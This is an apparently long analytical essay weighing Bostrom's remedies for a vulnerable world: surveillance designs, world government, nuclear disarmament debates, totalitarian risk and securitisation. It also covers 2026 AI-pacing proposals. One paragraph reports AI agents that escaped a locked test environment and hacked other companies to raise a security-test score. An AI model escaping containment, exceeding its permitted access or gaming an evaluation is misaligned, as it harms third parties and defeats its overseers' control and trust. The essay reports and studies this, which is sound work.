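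These methods protect innocent people's data from curious officials and from mass collection, but they don't determine what the system searches for. Software that can find a person planning to release a pathogen without revealing anything else could probably find a person planning a protest in the same way. *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (Leong, 2020) proposed watching only for threats above a certain scale. One commenter predicted that governments would soon want to use the system against conventional terrorism and then for general purposes. Such a search also needs a definite target, such as a shared phone number. It can't find a kind of threat that nobody has identified, just as a dog can't be trained to smell an unknown explosive.

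Requiring several permissions also trades speed for safety. Suppose five independent guardians each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt and a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable or refusing in a real emergency. If all five must agree, the chance that they are all corrupt is one in 100,000, but they would approve an urgent and legitimate request only 77 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, approval rises to 99.9 per cent, but the chance that a corrupt group controls the system rises to almost 1 per cent. Both calculations are too optimistic if the same ruler can appoint or threaten every guardian.

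### Watching things instead of people

In *Surveil things, not people*, the AI researcher Christiano (2018) worries, much as Bostrom does, that technology may reach a point where one person, freely using an equal share of humanity's resources, could easily destroy the world. He thinks society would have to change significantly to cope. He suggests that authorities track dangerous materials and machines, and take an interest in people only when they buy or use those items.

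The DNA screening rules and controls on fissile material already work partly in this way. The commenter who objected to Leong's proposal preferred this approach and compared it to gun control. American dealers must keep records of gun sales for at least 20 years, and some states require owners to report lost or stolen guns.

Monitoring dangerous objects rather than the whole population would protect the privacy of everyone who never touches one, and would reduce false alarms. Suppose that making a certain pathogen requires one of 100,000 specialized machines. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the machines each year, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to check, few enough to examine each one carefully. Wrongly flagging the same share of the world's people would produce 8.2 million false alarms.

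This approach works only if the weapon requires something unusual. For "easy nukes", tracking the ingredients would mean watching what everyone does at home. The commenter made the same point about cyber weapons, which people can write on any computer, and thought better defences were more promising than monitoring every computer owner. Leong replied that limited controls work decently for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or millions. That seems right where missing one attacker would be catastrophic, although inspectors would still have a much better chance tracking rare equipment than searching the whole population.

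### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen shares much of the usual horror at Bostrom's Panopticon. He calls it an extreme solution, best considered only if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. But he thinks it is worth asking whether anyone could design surveillance that enhances liberty, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people with freedoms and privacy at least as good as they have now and allowing them to develop most science and technology.

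By "provable" he means very strong guarantees. Some would be mathematical proofs, like the cryptographic ones Garfinkel describes, and others would be practical safeguards, because nobody can prove mathematically how a police force will behave. He offers the idea partly as an alternative to research on provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if good actors build the most capable systems. Surveillance could in principle also stop bad actors from building dangerous systems.

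Nielsen takes some encouragement from existing institutions. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the median citizen, and he is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and even the NSA seem to have done to individuals. He does not propose any of them as a model, but he wants to understand why the abuses have not been much worse. He also sees plenty of room for improvement, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition.

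The good record may depend on conditions that a universal system would remove. People can buy another phone, sue a company or support a law against it, and Nielsen notes that Apple has no power of life and death over them. A worldwide monitoring service would have no rival they could switch to. Nielsen thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing, and he counts this as an advantage of using surveillance to control AI. But it also makes it harder to introduce the competition he thinks past systems lacked. Several bodies could perhaps share the work and check one another, though someone would still have to make sure they did not all collude against the public.

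He leaves the design to future work, so there is no proposal yet with guarantees that others could test. Notes by Nottingham on other work by Nielsen describe a different kind of worn device, which would detect threats in the wearer's surroundings and help develop and deploy countermeasures immediately, somewhat like an extra immune system. A sensor that detected airborne pathogens would reveal much less about its owner than a freedom tag, but it would not protect against bombs. It could protect people against a biological attack already under way, even if nobody knew who had started it, provided that it recognized the pathogen and had a countermeasure that worked quickly enough.

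## Global governance strong enough to overrule states

A government could refuse to carry out surveillance, and even perfect surveillance would not stop a government from going to war. Bostrom proposes effective global governance to address both problems, and he argues that it may have to exist before anyone can see the danger.

### The powers it would need

Bostrom thinks a world authority would have to be able to do four things:

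1. Prevent wars between great powers.
2. Suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction.
3. Regulate how people develop and use technologies that might be black balls.
4. Manage the very worst cases in which many parties each damage something they share, such as the climate.

To do any of these reliably, it would have to compel states that refuse, including states that will not police their own territory.

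The global authority would need no wider powers, and the hypothesis itself does not require it to have anyone's consent. Bostrom writes that the authority need not be able to stabilize the world "using only fully legitimate means", though he allows that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons.

No existing body has these powers. The United Nations Security Council can order states to act and can authorize force against them, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and all five have nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a state can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

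### The country that protects privacy

If one person could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger everybody. If each of 195 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of maintaining adequate policing, the chance that all of them did would be about 14 per cent.

Bostrom calls a state that refuses "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy and it governs admirably in every other way. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would impose a far larger risk on its neighbours. He would accept any other mechanism that prevented misuse with virtually perfect reliability. A country might manage that without cameras if the pathogen required rare equipment, but probably not if people could make it in a kitchen.

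The authority would therefore have power over few subjects but would intervene deeply in each country's affairs. To judge whether a state's policing was good enough, inspectors would have to examine its police, laboratories and perhaps courts. In every country that ran its own system, they would also have to test it with millions of staged attempts. If a democracy failed the test and its voters still refused to change the law, the authority would have to overrule the voters.

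The argument is much weaker for less destructive weapons. If each attacker could destroy one city, a few lax countries would make the world more dangerous without necessarily devastating civilization, and their neighbours could search people and goods at the border.

### Why surveillance at home cannot stop a first strike

In the "safe first strike" scenario, even if a government watched every one of its citizens, it might not know what its rival intended, so it would still have a reason to strike first.

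Bostrom can imagine some indirect benefits. For instance, better surveillance might make it easier to check that states are keeping to an arms treaty. But he finds it equally plausible that stronger control at home would make such conflicts worse.

The scenario has some historical precedent. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for part of the Cold War, the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. Bostrom also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI are again threatening nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. He thinks future black balls of this type could come from biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI itself.

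### One dominant superpower

Bostrom accepts that, in theory, one dominant superpower could substitute for a world government, because the hypothesis concerns only whether civilization survives. An inspection that one country imposes can be just as effective at finding a hidden laboratory as one that 190 countries have agreed on, and it might come sooner. Bostrom adds in a note that if one country were that dominant, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist.

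One worry is that nobody could overrule the superpower. It could ban a dangerous technology abroad and keep developing it at home, and other countries would have to trust its judgement.

The superpower would also have to be able to defeat states with nuclear weapons. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig, a scholar of international relations at Cardiff University, considers whether the United States could gain this ability by combining offensive nuclear forces with missile defences. Russia and China would then have to join an American-led order or face defeat. Craig thinks such a policy would carry tremendous risks of nuclear war and, if it succeeded, would produce an American world state.

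His objection is particularly damaging to the superpower route as a remedy for "safe first strike". To overrule a nuclear-armed rival by force, a superpower must be able to attack it without suffering unacceptable retaliation. But that ability is the source of the danger in this scenario, and the rival would have a strong reason to act before the superpower acquired it.

### A world state or a union of equals

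Craig and the political scientist Daniel Deudney have reopened an old debate about whether nuclear weapons make a world state necessary. Their arguments concern nuclear war rather than black balls in general, but the authority they disagree about is much like the one Bostrom describes.

Craig expects a nuclear war eventually, because several states have thermonuclear weapons and no authority can stop them from using them. But he also thinks fear of those weapons helps keep the present order stable, so trying to replace that order could itself cause a nuclear war. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of war within a century is about 63 per cent. His prediction assumes that the risk does not fall towards zero, as it might if people came to regard nuclear war as unthinkable. Craig replies that they could later change their minds.

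Craig concludes that only a "Weberian" world state would solve the problem permanently. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state by its monopoly of legitimate force, and Craig's world state would need a monopoly of the weapons used to wage war. Without that monopoly, a nuclear-armed state could defy the world government's laws, and the world government would have to give in or fight.

Deudney agrees that the present system of states cannot provide security, but he fears that a state powerful enough to disarm everyone could kill its own citizens with nobody to stop it. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) therefore proposes a confederal union that members could leave. Neither the union nor its members would have nuclear weapons ready to use.

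Deudney's plan begins with a full inventory of fissile material. The world's stock would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. States would dismantle their bombs but keep the means to rebuild them, in hardened and well-defended sites that other member states could monitor. A government that wanted to use a bomb would first have to rebuild one while others watched. More than one authority would have to approve its use, and leaders who broke the rules could face criminal trial. Deudney also suggests occasionally exploding a bomb in a remote place, with the responsible officials sitting as close as is safe, so that they do not forget what it does.

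Such a union would greatly reduce the pressure to decide within minutes, which is an improvement on "safe first strike". In a crisis, though, members might race to rebuild, and the first to finish could gain the advantage that a first striker has now. The defended sites are meant to make such a race less tempting. Because members could leave, the union would not be effective global governance in Bostrom's sense. It also relies on a scarce, easily detected material, and a pathogen or a computer program may not require one.

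Craig objects to Deudney's earlier versions of the idea for two reasons. One is that a liberal order led by the United States would look to Russia and China like American rule, as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy looked to Stalin in 1946. The other is that bombs are small and easy to hide, so any agency able to catch cheats would need much of the power Deudney wants to avoid.

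The 2024 proposal partly answers the first objection. Deudney suggests that states without nuclear weapons could adopt parts of the plan among themselves and then press the nuclear powers to join. The second objection is harder to answer, although openness among members would make cheating riskier.

Craig's own proposal has a similar weakness. He says the great powers must compromise because the present system threatens all of them, but it has threatened them for decades and they have not compromised. They would also have to agree on who would run the world state, and whoever controlled its weapons would have more power than any government has now.

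### Why states keep their weapons

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, asks why governments that recognize the danger have not acted on it. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, but both their countries kept their nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones infers that states that rely on deterrence cannot be acting only to survive, because a failure of deterrence could destroy them.

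The proposed explanation is "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Nuclear weapons become part of a country's identity, and a familiar rivalry can sustain that identity even while putting the country in physical danger. NATO, for example, has declared that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to seek "common security" with their adversaries instead of security against them, and hopes that liberal states will come to see nuclear weapons as a betrayal of their own values.

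Lewis-Jones dismisses survival too quickly as a motive. A government can believe that everyone would be safer without nuclear weapons and still think that the greatest risk is giving up its own while a rival keeps some. Distrust is enough to explain why such a government would keep its weapons. If distrust is the obstacle, governments would probably disarm once they could reliably check on each other, whereas some would still refuse if the obstacle is identity.

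Nobody has run that test on a great power. South Africa dismantled its own nuclear weapons around 1990, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet ones on their territory, so having nuclear weapons does not always give a state an identity it cannot abandon. But none of those countries was a superpower with a decades-long nuclear rivalry. If Lewis-Jones is even partly right, a better inspection system would not be enough to persuade states to accept an authority above them.

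### How the attempt could start a war

Craig's dilemma provides one of the best arguments against world government. A state may prefer to fight while it still can if it expects a new authority to disarm it or fall under its rivals' control.

The payoffs used earlier for "safe first strike" show how this could happen. Peace was worth 1 to each side, striking first was worth 0.8 and being struck was worth 0. Suppose a government values life under an authority run by its rival at 0.7. If it thinks the authority is about to take over, it does better by striking first, even if it is certain the rival would never attack. With secure retaliation, striking first is worth almost nothing, so the government would more likely keep its weapons and refuse to join. It is therefore safest to build an authority while deterrence works, but governments also see the least need for one then.

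Whether the attempt is worth the danger depends on how likely nuclear war is without it. Suppose an attempt either succeeds and ends the risk of nuclear war, causes a war, or fails and changes nothing. If *s* is the chance of success and *w* the chance of causing a war, the attempt makes war over the next 50 years less likely only if the chance of avoiding war without it is below *s*/(*s* + *w*). If success is four times as likely as causing a war, the attempt is worthwhile when the existing risk is above about 0.45 per cent a year. That threshold rises to about 1.4 per cent if the two are equally likely, and to about 3.2 per cent if causing a war is four times as likely as success.

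Experts disagree about the existing risk of nuclear war by enough to change the result of the calculation. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. An even chance over 45 years is about 1.5 per cent a year. He also notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk has always been very low. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a successful world authority becomes a tyranny, so it understates the risk of trying to create one.

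### Preparing before the danger is visible

If an authority is safest to build in calm times, that is one reason to start early. Bostrom's own reason for starting early is that international agreement takes too long. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms everyone can accept and set up an institution to carry them out. One reluctant country can delay the process for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind.

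By contrast, there might be only days of warning. Bostrom points out that the time available could even be negative, if people could deny the danger until it was too late or if explaining it publicly would teach attackers what to do.

Bostrom's main evidence is that the superpowers failed to disarm during the Cold War, even though getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons would also have saved a great deal of money. He estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on these weapons.

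Many governments thought nuclear weapons kept them safe, so they did not all want to disarm. The Cold War is therefore weaker evidence about how states would handle a technology that every government would like to see disappear, such as a pathogen that would kill its own people too. This is a better reply than saying that states failed to disarm because the risk was too small to force them to, which Bostrom calls "rather shaky ground" on which to rest the fate of civilization.

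Deudney also gives arms control more credit. The treaties that accompanied the end of the Cold War led to substantial reductions, and the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. He argues that Gorbachev and Reagan could act so quickly partly because both had come to see nuclear weapons as a threat to all humanity. This century, however, the United States has withdrawn from several landmark treaties, and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Deudney blames governments for abandoning measures that worked. He may be right, but those measures would have been harder to abandon under an authority able to hold states to their promises.

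The Montreal Protocol is the best example of states agreeing to be bound by decisions they vote against. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. States signed the protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that stay out. A large enough majority of members can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind the minority too, although a member can still withdraw.

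The ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and no country's military security depended on them. Even so, agreement took 13 years, which would be far too long if a dangerous recipe were already on the internet. But once the protocol existed, its members took only three years to replace a planned 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals with a complete phase-out. This supports a modest version of Bostrom's fourth premise, that existing institutions can respond much faster than ones states have yet to negotiate. These institutions need not be world governments. A standing treaty on dangerous biology, with inspectors and majority voting, might provide much of the same speed.

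### AI policy in 2026

Recent events in AI are a rough test of how quickly governments act after a warning. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training. The prisoner's dilemma in the headline is that a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

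A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. The signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

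This is close to Bostrom's argument about timing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz makes the connection nearly explicit, warning that without groundwork laid in advance, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or resort to much worse methods. But the letter is only a request and gives no one new power over others.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought AI companies should be disciplined by product liability rather than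 by a system of government approvals (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Policymakers elsewhere were also divided, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

In November, Amodei followed this with proposals for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Amodei also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let leading companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei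 Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although leaders of several rival companies also called for limits.

The proposals would create binding power over companies but not over states. If Congress passed all of them, the American government could stop an American company but not a Chinese one, and no other country could stop the American government.

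Talks between the United States and China have produced even fewer binding commitments. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither government has accepted inspections or penalties.

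Draft treaties to halt superintelligence go much further. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to check that members complied. Large numbers of advanced chips are hard to hide, so for now inspectors could monitor them much as they monitor fissile material.

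A treaty of this kind is the only one of these measures that would create binding power over states, and the institute acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Even if adopted, it would directly bind only the states that joined. If a nuclear-armed state stayed out and built its own data centres, the coalition would have to persuade, pay or threaten it, and a serious threat would carry the risk of war that worries Craig.

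## Whether the remedy is more dangerous than the threat

A world authority able to disarm nuclear states could also oppress everyone, and no outside army would be left to stop it. Bostrom admits that his remedies could go badly wrong, but he doesn't say whether they would be worse than the dangers they address. His critics think they might be. The most alarming possibility they raise is a permanent tyranny that nobody inside can overthrow and that has no outside rival.

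### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan explains how this could happen in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan concludes that luck played a large part in their failure.

Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions starved. Totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing the lives and wealth it required.

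Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can protect its officials from such comparisons by closing its borders, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and eventually it falls so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would avoid both problems, because its officials would have no better-run country to look at and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

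Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He describes these estimates as guesswork, and they rest on very few cases. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. The 250-fold difference between the last two figures reflects how much he thinks outside rivals matter, but it isn't evidence that they matter that much.

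An authority with power over only the most dangerous weapons and technologies would leave nearly 200 governments free to tax, educate and treat their citizens differently, and officials could see which of them did better. Unhappy citizens could also still move to another country. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that nobody could do so under a full world government. A narrow authority would therefore preserve the comparisons between countries that, on Caplan's account, undermined Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism. But no coalition of armies could defeat it the way the Allies defeated Nazi Germany.

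A global agency created to prevent catastrophes might not stay limited to that task. Caplan expects that a world environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental policy affects the whole economy. An agency that had to judge every country's police and laboratories would have similar reasons to expand.

Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last much longer. They already controlled their populations well, and after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to such regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He therefore worries more about technologies that could expose or prevent doubt, such as brain scans and genetic screening, and about dictators who live much longer.

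If Caplan is right, most of the risk of permanent tyranny comes from Bostrom's global governance rather than his preventive policing. But Caplan was writing before AI could interpret years of recorded speech. If officials also had to wear Bostrom's "freedom tags", the system might identify a reformer like Gorbachev long before he reached the top.

In correspondence that Caplan reports in a footnote, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system of states does. Caplan agrees that any world government would begin democratically, but he sees at least a modest chance that it would become totalitarian, and by then no free country would be left outside it. There is some historical evidence for both views. Democracies have collapsed into dictatorships, as Germany's did in 1933. Long-established democracies very rarely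 have, but a world government would be a new one.

Caplan concedes that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. Bostrom reaches a similar conditional conclusion, and the two differ mainly on how far to trust people who predict such doom. Caplan thinks few problems have turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and he fears that exaggerated worries about catastrophe will become the reason for creating a world government.

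A tyranny might also be bad at preventing catastrophes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan argues that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. But such regimes can deal well with problems their leaders take seriously, as Stalin did when he developed nuclear weapons very quickly. A world authority that became totalitarian might therefore keep catching would-be bombers but miss a Type-0 danger, because somebody would have to tell the rulers that a project they favoured could destroy everyone.

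### The Ye Wenjie effect

Preventive policing might also turn some people into attackers. Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and force her into a labour brigade, but later recruit her to work at a secret military base. By the time the base receives a message from an alien civilization, she despises humankind, and she invites the aliens to invade Earth.

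Ćirković believes that totalitarianism radicalizes many of the people in the apocalyptic residual. He therefore fears a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which creates more such people and makes the world more vulnerable. Frightened governments would then probably want even more surveillance.

His main illustration comes from a novel that also contains a counterexample. Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire whose radical environmentalism turned him against humanity. Bostrom's real examples are mixed too. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, spent three years in Egyptian prisons, where guards tortured him, but he had joined the militant underground as a teenager, long before his arrest. Repression probably produces some people who want mass destruction, but nobody has measured how many.

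Even if surveillance radicalized enough people to make attempts at mass destruction ten times as common, it would still reduce the number of successful attacks as long as it stopped more than 90 per cent of attempts. With a pathogen that could kill billions, however, even one success could be catastrophic, and a system with a 99 per cent chance of stopping all of 8,200 attempts would have only about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 82,000. The worst system would be harsh enough to radicalize people but too unreliable to catch them, and most real police states are probably closer to that than to Bostrom's Panopticon.

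Ye was also able to do so much harm only because the state had given her access to a powerful transmitter. Someone who shared her hatred and held a senior job in a worldwide monitoring service might be more dangerous than thousands of people outside it.

Ćirković finds it hopeful that people who turn to destruction because they oppose tyranny probably still have some moral convictions, which might make it easier to change their minds.

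### How a risk becomes an emergency

Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when an issue is taken out of ordinary politics and made a matter of survival. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers something people value, such as the nation. If enough people accept this, the government can do things it would normally have to debate at length or defend in court. For example, the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), the act allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution.

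Even if the threat is real, people who study securitisation ask who can declare an emergency, what powers the declaration gives them and who can declare it over.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical thinking about security may lead. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which can be uncertain and distant. A government can give up emergency powers once an invading army leaves, but nobody can prove that no civilization-destroying technology remains to be discovered. A government that treats every possible technology as a threat could therefore keep its emergency powers forever.

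Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for "humanity". People who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have often excluded some humans from it, for instance by classing them as savages. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would protect the interests of powerful countries and present them as everyone's. Something like this can happen even when everyone shares the danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members.

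One reply is that some interests are universal. A pathogen that could kill billions would endanger people in every country, and Bostrom supports policing only acts that a very large majority condemns. But he wants this majority to include "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" as well as the population, so powerful people would count for more. And even if everyone agrees that mass murder is wrong, somebody still has to decide which laboratories to close and which citizens to watch most closely.

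Cremer and Kemp use the name "Stomp Reflex" for the way governments use emergencies to reassert their authority. They cite disaster research suggesting that mass panic is a myth but that panic among elites is real. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. That correlation may partly reflect bad governments, which could be both more likely to use emergency powers and worse at rescuing people.

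Cremer and Kemp's nuclear example is closer to Bostrom's subject. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to surround its military with unprecedented secrecy. Cremer and Kemp argue that these changes made the country less democratic but not necessarily safer.

They also observe that the organizations that create the most dangerous technologies, such as armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states, are often the ones that control surveillance. This is probably their best objection to Bostrom's preventive policing, because a system run by such organizations might watch everyone except the people most able to cause a catastrophe.

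Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve any policy against catastrophic risks, and they think outright bans on dangerous technologies deserve more attention. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques, and this seems to have curtailed further research. Citizens would be a valuable check on experts who wanted to sacrifice a great deal for a speculative benefit. But a national assembly could also reject safeguards that everyone else needed to survive, and Bostrom thinks a world authority would then have to overrule it.

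### Existential security

Nathan Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, warns that treating dangers to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. For instance, a state that builds more weapons to make itself safer may increase the danger for everyone. He proposes "existential security", a framework meant to keep the urgency of security policy while protecting humankind as a whole. Sears would rely on mutual restraint and resilience, make states and global institutions responsible for both, and plan across generations.

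Resilience is an attractive alternative to surveillance, because vaccines and food reserves reduce the harm from a disaster whoever caused it. Mutual restraint suits Type-2a dangers, where a few states threaten one another. Lewis-Jones has applied Sears's framework to nuclear weapons. Mutual restraint would do much less against a Type-1 weapon, because the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, has no interest in restraint.

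Hobson and Corry credit Sears with making explicit what others in the field had left vague. But they think he carries over too much of the old logic of national security, in which a danger to survival justifies exceptional measures. Applying that logic to the whole planet may involve tacitly assuming something like a global state.

Others doubt that people should want to eliminate vulnerability at all. Liedo Fernández and Rueda defend it in *In defence of posthuman vulnerability* (2021), which Ćirković lists among the critical discussions of Bostrom's suggestions. This view is persuasive in ordinary life, since people who could never suffer harm would have little need of trust, care or courage. But Bostrom calls a world vulnerable only if its devastation is extremely likely by default, and people in a stabilized world would still fall ill and lose those they love. People can reasonably value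 that kind of vulnerability without wanting to be vulnerable to a pandemic that kills billions. The defence works better as an argument for limiting the remedy, because it gives people a reason to accept some remaining risk instead of pursuing perfect safety.

### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom's general reply is that his argument is conditional and gives only a reason that other considerations could outweigh. Ćirković accepts this, although he fears the remedy himself, and thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom. On Ćirković's reading, Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. If humanity is unlucky enough, something like the Panopticon could be necessary.

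Cremer and Kemp are wrong to call extreme policing and widespread surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", but they have a better point about how other people could use his argument. Bostrom's 2019 paper appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and they think aspiring autocrats could easily use such ideas to undermine democratic institutions. His argument is conditional on the world being vulnerable, but that offers little protection against misuse, because a ruler who wants more surveillance can simply announce that it is.

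Bostrom also replies that he acknowledges the drawbacks, and his paper lists several serious ones. Surveillance could let a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority control every part of life, and people who thought everything they said was being recorded might become guarded and bland. A world government could become a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way, which is essentially Caplan's argument. Bostrom sets these drawbacks against possible benefits such as less crime, milder punishments, more trust and an end to wars between states.

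His position has hardly changed since. In the *Aeon* essay of February 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe again treat the hypothesis as an open question and decline to judge whether the remedy is more dangerous than the threat. "None of this seems very appealing," they write of the remedies. They suggest that leaders start with partial measures, such as giving the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to verify that states comply. But they end by repeating the 2019 paper's closing advice to people with influence over policing or global governance, this time for a general audience. Cremer and Kemp object to that passage in particular. In his later podcast interview, Bostrom still described himself as fairly agnostic about what would be best.

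### Building in calm or in panic

The *Aeon* essay leaves out Bostrom's reply that a careful surveillance project could pre-empt a panicked one. Whether a careful project would reduce the risk of totalitarianism depends on how likely a crisis is and how well the safeguards would survive it.

Suppose that over the next century there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis frightening enough to start a panicked project, and a 30 per cent chance that such a project ends in tyranny. Without a calm project, the risk of tyranny from a panicked one is 6 per cent. A calm project brings its own risk whether or not a crisis ever comes, so it lowers the overall risk of tyranny only if its own risk is below 6 per cent. This assumes its safeguards would hold in a crisis. If a frightened government in a crisis still had a 20 per cent chance of turning the finished system into a tyranny, the calm project's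 own risk would have to be below about 2 per cent.

American experience suggests that such safeguards often fail. In 1978, after agencies had spied on citizens for political reasons, Congress passed a law requiring a special court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance inside the country. Within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to bypass that court. Newspapers revealed the programme four years later, and in 2008 Congress made much of it legal. The 1978 law was still useful, because critics could point to the rules the government had ignored. But it failed in a crisis, which is when safeguards matter most to Bostrom's reply.

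Germany's 1919 constitution gave the president emergency powers to protect the republic, and in 1933 Hitler's government used those powers to destroy it.

A government could still use calm times to draft laws, technical standards and expiry dates, and test them in small trials. If it did no more than that, it would be less prepared for a black ball that came with only a few days' warning.

### The trade-off as an inequality

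Bostrom adds that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection from devastation. Put as an inequality, the remedy is worth having only if

*p* × *r* × *D* > *q* × *T* + *C*

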